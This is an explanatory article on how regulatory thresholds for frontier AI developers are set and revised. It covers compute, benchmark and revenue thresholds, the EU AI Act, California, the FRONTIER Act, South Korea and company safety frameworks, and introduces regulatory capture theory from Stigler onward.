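# Who sets the thresholds for AI developers: regulatory capture and fairness when a regulator updates its benchmarks

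## What is a regulatory threshold for AI, and why does it have to be updated?

A regulatory threshold for artificial intelligence is the value at which a legal duty, review or restriction begins to apply to an AI model or its developer. Lawmakers use thresholds to put heavier duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, without burdening everyone who writes software. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer above a threshold is a covered developer and must meet the duties that apply there, such as filing a report or publishing a safety plan.

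AI changes so quickly that a numerical threshold that matched the frontier when a legislature voted on it may no longer match it two years later. Someone therefore needs the power to change the threshold. Who should have that power, and within what limits, is contested in AI law.

### The parts of a threshold

A regulatory threshold has four parts: the quantity the law measures, the method of measuring it, the cut-off value, and the consequence of crossing it. Anyone who can change one of these parts can change which developers have obligations or what those obligations are.

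The obvious part of a regulatory threshold is its cut-off. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's cut-off but below the one in the US executive order.

How a regulator measures a model attracts less notice than the threshold number, but can matter as much. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer rewards it for good answers. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If the regulator counts only pretraining, the model falls below a threshold of 10^26. If the regulator counts both stages, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold, though the number in the law hasn't changed. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, give the regulator even more choices about how to measure. Ho, Denain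 and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that a score often depends heavily on the prompt, on the software wrapped around the model and on how much computation the model may use while answering.

The best example of a change in what a threshold measures is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, traces its redrafts. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, *or* if developers could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test, so the bill applied only if training took more than 10^26 operations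 *and* cost more than $100 million. Both drafts used the figure of 10^26, but only the earlier one would have covered cheap, efficient and highly capable models.

Changing the consequence of crossing a threshold does not change which models cross it, but it can change which companies have a particular duty. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has two tiers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have some basic duties, and those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. If the legislature moved the framework duty to the lower tier, smaller developers would have to publish one too, even though both thresholds stayed the same.

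### Compute, benchmark scores and revenue

Most thresholds rest on training compute, a benchmark score or the company's revenue. Compute is popular with lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so know early whether the law will apply, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk the law is meant to address, and *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions built from nested proxies are particularly prone to drift away from their purpose.

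A benchmark score comes closer to serving that purpose because it measures something the model can do. A threshold based on such a score is called a capability threshold. It creates uncertainty for the developer, who learns the score only once the model exists. Two honest testers with different set-ups may also disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

Revenue is the easiest of the three to establish, because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold reliably spares start-ups. But revenue doesn't measure anything about the model, so a company with few customers and a dangerous model stays below the threshold. Legislators therefore tend to pair revenue with a technical measure, as California did, and use revenue only to determine which frontier developers can afford the heavier duties.

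All of these thresholds determine *who is regulated*. Another kind determines when a particular model needs safeguards, or may not be released at all. AI companies already include such thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, describes how companies specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Testers can check whether a model has reached such a threshold by giving novices a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

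A draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated in Washington in October 2026 contained two kinds of threshold. It classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that the government could prohibit a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates objected that this test would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

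Mistakes in the two kinds of threshold have different consequences. If a coverage threshold is too low, some harmless developers have to fill in forms. If a release threshold is too low, a safe product stays off the market, and if it is too high, a dangerous one is released. A crude measure such as compute is therefore much easier to defend for deciding whom to examine than what to forbid.

### Why a fixed value goes stale

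Compute thresholds become outdated mainly because training becomes more efficient. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the same number of operations produces more capable models over time.

Ho and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, tried to measure how fast this happens. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which placed all the AI models and benchmarks on one scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, where the training recipe stays the same within a generation, and got an average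 of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability shrinks each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year (10^26 ÷ 6) and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 ÷ 36). A model built two years from now with the same capabilities as the original would fall well below both a fixed legal threshold of 10^26 and the EU's threshold of 10^25.

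The sixfold figure is soft. Depending on which Llama generation they used, Ho and colleagues got anything from no gain at all to a factor of 50 a year, and they had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold a year, from earlier work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. The slower rates postpone the problem without removing it:

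| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

*What a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take later.*

Evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier models will not necessarily stay above a threshold set today, even though the leading companies keep enlarging their training runs, roughly fivefold a year for the biggest according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These include some that advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training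 with OpenAI's* led with this disclosure. According to a LessWrong discussion opened by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the count includes the training that follows pretraining, so the figure is not low because a stage was left out. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's very largest models having used more. Even so, the 10^26 threshold, which lawmakers chose in 2023 to pick out the next generation of models, is now too high to cover much of what one leading company sells.

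A second cause is that developers add much of a model's capability after pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft rested on the belief that capability comes from bigger pretraining runs. Reasoning models weaken that link. They learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, and part of their strength comes from computation during use, which no count of training operations includes. The EU's threshold refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording can be read broadly enough to close the gap. He also thought that pretraining might soon stop producing large gains. That now looks premature, since curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show their pretrained models improving over time, but his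 legal point does not depend on it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models.

Lawmakers could base thresholds on benchmark scores instead of compute, but benchmarks also become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When researchers published it in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score much above 93% is impossible, and companies have stopped reporting their results. Such a test is called saturated. The strongest models all score just below the highest achievable mark,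 so no cut-off can separate an exceptional model from a merely good one. The regulator then needs a harder test and has to decide which score on it corresponds to the old threshold. Finding good replacements is not getting easier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

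### When a fixed line catches too much

A fixed threshold can also become too broad, covering models that nobody would call frontier any more. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St. reported. In late November he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed cut-off of 10^25, and argued that the cost of complying would give well-funded laboratories an edge over smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure suggests a smaller gap, at least for Anthropic, most of whose 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed cut-off. But Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more models over time. If the largest runs grow fivefold a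 year, a threshold set at the frontier will be 100 times below it in just under three years.

How soon ordinary companies reach such a threshold depends partly on the price of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million in five years. SB 1047's drafters had this in mind when they added the cost test to the final draft, which would have exempted large but cheap models.

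Capability thresholds become over-inclusive much faster. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a steeper example. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

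These are the costs of running a model, not training one, and they depend on what is counted. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that, adjusted for quality, they roughly halved in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more words to finish one. But a capability threshold depends on whether ordinary developers can reach the score at all, and the evidence on that is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 permanently tied its performance test to what a large model could do in 2024, and Epoch AI's finding suggests that models running on home computers would eventually have met it.

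So an outdated compute threshold mostly misses capable models, while an outdated score threshold mostly catches ordinary ones. A legislature could try to write a formula that corrects for both, but it would have to know the rate of progress in advance, and published estimates of that rate range from zero to fiftyfold. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is carrying out SB 53, describes a tradeoff between making rules too early, which may entrench policies that do not work, and making them too late, which leaves serious risks unaddressed in the meantime.

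The remaining option is for some person or body to revise the threshold after the law has passed. A fixed threshold will fail within a few years, by covering either too many companies or too few. But whoever can revise it decides which companies bear the law's costs and which escape them, so every company near the threshold has a reason to try to steer the decision. Political scientists call this danger regulatory capture.

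## Who sets and revises the thresholds today?

Legislatures chose most of the threshold values in force today, but they have given other bodies very different powers to change them. The European Commission can rewrite the EU's figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A California department can only recommend a change to lawmakers. The most detailed bill in the US Congress would let an official raise the thresholds but never lower them. AI companies set the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks and can revise them.

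### The European Union's number

A general-purpose model can enter the AI Act's "systemic risk" category without crossing the compute threshold of 10^25 training operations. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's text of the Act as it stood in July 2026, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities.

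Recital 111, a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal standard therefore rises whenever somebody releases a model that surpasses them, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until somebody changes it. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2024 may be far behind the most advanced models by now, but the Act still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

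The recital also describes training as including pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before release.

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement them with benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission judges when an update is necessary. The article sets no timetable or direction, so the Commission could raise the figure to 10^26, lower it, or add a benchmark score.

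It would do so through a delegated act, an EU rule by which the Commission amends non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts designated by each member state. Once it adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, at the same time. The act enters into force unless one of them objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can reject the Commission's number but can't substitute their own. Under the EU's treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments, so one or two large countries can't stop a change alone.

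Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but earlier delegated acts stay in force. Otherwise the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them objects.

Developers have no right to a hearing in this procedure. The only consultation Article 97 requires is with the member states' experts. Under Recital 111, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should also engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts, but a recital only guides how a law is read and creates no duty of its own.

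### Two years without a change

The Commission has had this power since the Act entered into force in August 2024. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to use it. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and other experts also supported a revision, because they thought the figure outdated, and wanted companies to have a way to rebut the classification.

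The revision then stalled. An internal Commission document of February 2026 sorted the pending rules under the AI Act into priorities and items to set aside. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission set aside the criteria for designating individual models. It was unclear whether this ruled them out for the year.

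By April the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, even though experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the old one, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In July, Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify the rules, but did not use it to change the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, days before the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

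Leaving the figure unchanged is also a decision about who is covered, because more companies reach it each year, including the European ones that France and Germany wanted to protect. LexisNexis points out that the Commission decides when to adopt such measures if the basic law doesn't specify timing. Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act only if the Commission proposes one.

The technical groundwork for a different measure exists. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside researchers, including one on training-compute thresholds, one on safety benchmarks and one on how to identify high-impact capabilities (European Commission, 2025).

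The capability proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would replace a single test with a combined score. The regulator would pick a varied set of benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond for knowledge and science, hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval for programming. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, would then find the weighted combination of scores that best captures how models differ. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a single score can summarize much of the information. A model would be classed as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached that of a reference model.

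The researchers leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, which is to decide on legal, policy and risk grounds rather than statistical ones. Choosing a model from early 2025 would bring a great many developers under the rules, while choosing one from late 2026 might bring in three or four. The authority would also have to replace the benchmarks quickly, because high scores on GPQA Diamond and similar tests soon become cheap to reach.

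### Designating and contesting a single model

The Commission can also designate a particular model without changing the threshold. To do so, it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets a fixed number only for reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

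One of the Joint Research Centre's studies would give this criterion more weight. The study offers a method for measuring and reporting how many people use a model, as CADE describes in *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A threshold based on users would cover a different group of companies from one based on compute, because a mediocre chatbot inside a popular app could cross it, while a powerful model with few customers would not.

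Under Article 52, the Commission can also amend the Annex XIII criteria by the same delegated-act procedure. The same body can therefore change the criteria and decide whether a given model meets them.

A scientific panel provides an outside check. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms, cannot have conflicts of interest with AI providers, and publicly declare their interests. Most work at universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, which lists Bengio among the members.

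The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 90 requires the panel to give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then investigate and may designate the model, but it doesn't have to do either. A third of the members can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer, and the Office may refuse. The panel can also advise on how to measure a model, but it has no power over the threshold.

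A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it bears the burden of proof. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, such arguments should rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

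A developer whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative or after an alert can also request a reassessment after six months, provided it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. In this industry, a company may replace a model within that time. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

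Developers can challenge a Commission decision about their own model in the EU's General Court, as they can any other Commission decision addressed to them. Challenging a delegated act that changes the threshold for everyone is harder, because a company must first show that the act concerns it directly.

### US states

California's legislature kept the power to update SB 53's two tiers. Each year the state's Department of Technology advises lawmakers on whether to change the legal definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

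The statute directs the department to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and to prefer definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. But the department's recommendations are not binding. Changing a threshold requires both houses to pass a bill and the governor to sign it or let it become law without a signature.

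Changing the threshold through legislation takes time. Suppose the department recommends a lower compute threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agrees at once. An ordinary California bill passed that year takes effect on 1 January 2028. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same capability would by then take only a sixth of the compute. The department would have to base its recommendation on where it expects the technology to be in 2028, or the threshold would be out of date when it took effect.

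SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given an agency more power. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the final version would have kept the threshold at 10^26 operations until 2027. After that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation, along with a separate figure for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. If the agency had adopted no regulation by then, the original figures would have stayed in place.

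Only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost test, so the agency would have found it easier to loosen the rules than to tighten them. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million, so that a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 to cover efficient new models, it would have covered none of them, because every run between the two thresholds would have cost less than $100 million. Raising the threshold, however, would have released developers immediately. Developers would also have assessed the cost themselves, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

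New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that wants to change the thresholds in every state must lobby each state separately, which is one reason the industry has asked Congress for a single federal rule.

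### Federal orders and bills

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Congress has enacted no threshold, and the threshold under the later Executive Order 14409 is classified.

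The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Above that, it sets two tiers of developer based on revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

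These tiers differ from those in an earlier discussion draft, which covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The drafters made the change before there was a regulator to lobby. The new test covers a laboratory that spends billions of dollars and sells almost nothing, but exempts a company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent only $800 million on AI over three years.

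The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise any of these values by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule, and it would not cancel obligations that had already arisen.

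The instructions for setting the values do not fit well with this limit. The Under Secretary is to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. The factors to weigh include better algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation, and the expected effect on regulated companies. Better algorithms make dangerous capabilities available with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could at most refuse to raise it. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's frontier models, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

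The Under Secretary would have to use notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones. An affected company could then sue, and a court could set aside the rule if it was arbitrary. *Legal Considerations* mentions two recent developments that make updates riskier for agencies. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and under the "major questions doctrine" they expect clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic or political significance. The bill explicitly grants the power to raise a threshold, so a modest increase would probably survive a challenge under that doctrine.

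Benchmarks would be set separately. Each very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of this plan adequate before issuing the licence, and would have to revoke the licence if technology made the methods obsolete. Two licensed organisations could therefore test similar models with different benchmarks, and each developer would choose which organisation to retain.

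The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute this provision targets. A developer could then concentrate its lobbying on one official in Washington instead of several state governments.

A 2025 Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also starts at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's new number becomes law if lawmakers do nothing. Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (2026), would require certain developers to report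 incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, and its first operative provision concerns the designation of the models it covers.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute to identify and reduce risks and to monitor for safety incidents. A presidential decree, rather than the Act itself, sets that amount at 10^26 operations. The government can amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly, after giving the public notice of the draft. This is probably the easiest to update of the arrangements in force. The legislature's main safeguard is its power to amend the Act to specify a number.

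### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The laws above mostly determine which companies have duties. They specify much less about when a model is too dangerous to release, which still depends largely on thresholds the companies write. Developers publish these thresholds and their tests in their safety frameworks, and reserve the right to revise both.

Google changed one of these thresholds in 2025. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. In the February version, a model reached the level for help with cyberattacks if it could significantly assist high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. In the September version, a model reaches the level if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

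Somebody could try to measure whether a model met the tenfold test, for example by comparing how long skilled attackers need with and without it. To apply the newer test, Google must also estimate how many people would misuse the model, which targets they would choose and how much damage would follow. The newer test is arguably closer to what matters, since a tenfold saving on a rare kind of attack may do little harm. But it leaves more to Google's judgement, and an outsider with the same test results could reach a different answer. The wording doesn't make clear whether the change made the threshold stricter or looser.

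Google also changed its test of cyber skills, which is a set of hacking challenges. It uses an "alert threshold" to detect when a model is getting close to the critical level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that alert threshold in 2025. Later that year, after its models had solved most of the older challenges, Google introduced a harder set. There is a good technical reason to replace a nearly saturated test, but the company whose product was approaching the threshold rewrote both the threshold and the test, and no outside body had to approve either change.

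California's SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act contains the same 30-day rule and would add a yearly audit by a third party with no financial stake in the developer.

That audit would check whether the developer complied with its own framework. A developer that loosened a threshold in March and met the looser version for the rest of the year could pass. To address this, the bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. For the very large developers, a verification organisation would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires. Smaller developers would face only the minimum requirements and the audit.

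| Arrangement | Current or proposed threshold | Who can change it | When | Whom they must consult | Who can block or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations, as a presumption | European Commission, by delegated act | When the Commission finds it necessary | Experts from the member states | Parliament or Council can object within three months, extendable to six; a developer can contest its own model's classification |
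| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Legislature, after a department's recommendations | Recommendations yearly, the first due by 1 January 2027 | Academics, industry, open-source community, government bodies | Either house, or the governor by veto |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations | Government, by presidential decree | No fixed schedule | The public, through advance notice | National Assembly, by amending the Act |
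| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations; revenue and AI spending for the upper tiers | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only | Review at least every two years | The public, through notice and comment | Courts, or Congress by a new law |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Capability levels that each company defines | The company | At will; California requires a yearly review by large developers | Nobody | Nobody in advance; California requires large developers to publish a justification |

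*Who can move the main thresholds in force or pending in December 2026.*

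## What is regulatory capture, and how would it show in a threshold?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry or part of it. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define the term. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies it to any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a company that talks a regulator out of a pointless rule has captured the regulator. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss apply the term only when regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

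Suppose a regulator raises a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations after several meetings with a developer whose model used 4 × 10^25. The meetings were lobbying, which is an attempt to influence a decision. Lobbying can fail, or it can succeed to everyone's benefit. If the developer supplied sound measurements showing that models of this size are harmless, the regulator relied on outside expertise and got the right answer. If the regulator's staff misread the measurements, the new threshold is an error. The change is capture only if the developer pushed for a threshold that leaves dangerous models uncovered and that push helps explain why the regulator chose it. Someone who knows only about the meetings and the new threshold can't tell which of these happened.

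Regulators can't avoid the risk by refusing to talk to companies. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence on US AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because companies know things about the technology that officials don't. *Law Proofing the Future* says capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, regulators know less than the industry, and resources are concentrated in a few companies, all of which are true of AI.

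### Why an industry might want regulation

The modern theory begins with George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers came to identify the article with the idea.

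Stigler started from the government's power to compel, which no company has. An industry could ask the government for cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the profits of existing companies. One of his examples was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry.

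Voters tolerate such a policy because each of them loses so little. The $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile. If 100 companies had shared a gain of $2.5 billion, each would have received $25 million a year and could have afforded a staff of lobbyists. Voters also choose representatives only every few years, and on many issues at once, so they cannot reject a quota on its own. The industry can offer a political party votes, campaign money and jobs for party workers. According to a retrospective in ProMarket (2021), Stigler borrowed part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large ones.

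One of Stigler's tests used the legal weight limits for trucks, which every US state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Comparing the states, Stigler found that limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks threatened the railways less, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks.

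The result for roads doesn't favour Stigler's theory over its rivals, since a public-spirited engineer would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. The result for rail hauls is stronger evidence for it, though states with long hauls may have had other reasons to permit heavy trucks.

Stigler also found that small firms had more political influence than their market share would have given them, which limited the power of big companies. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. A legislature regulating AI might likewise spare small developers, as California did with SB 53's revenue threshold.

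An essay in ProMarket on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's most notable weakness. Carpenter and Moss add that Stigler's model leaves out the kind of capture people now complain about most. In what they call corrosive capture, companies get a rule weakened or get officials to stop enforcing it. They suggest that companies can unite more easily around weaker rules than around barriers to entry, because weaker rules lower costs for all of them, while a barrier helps some at the expense of others.

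### Information and culture

Companies can also steer a regulator without offering money or votes, because the regulator depends on them for facts and expertise. This is called information capture. A developer knows how much compute it used and how its unreleased models performed in internal tests, and a regulator may be able to learn this only from the developer. Suppose the developer ran 13 safety tests on models just above a threshold, and the models did something dangerous in one of them. If the developer reports only the other 12 results, the regulator may raise the threshold in good faith, based on accurate but incomplete information.

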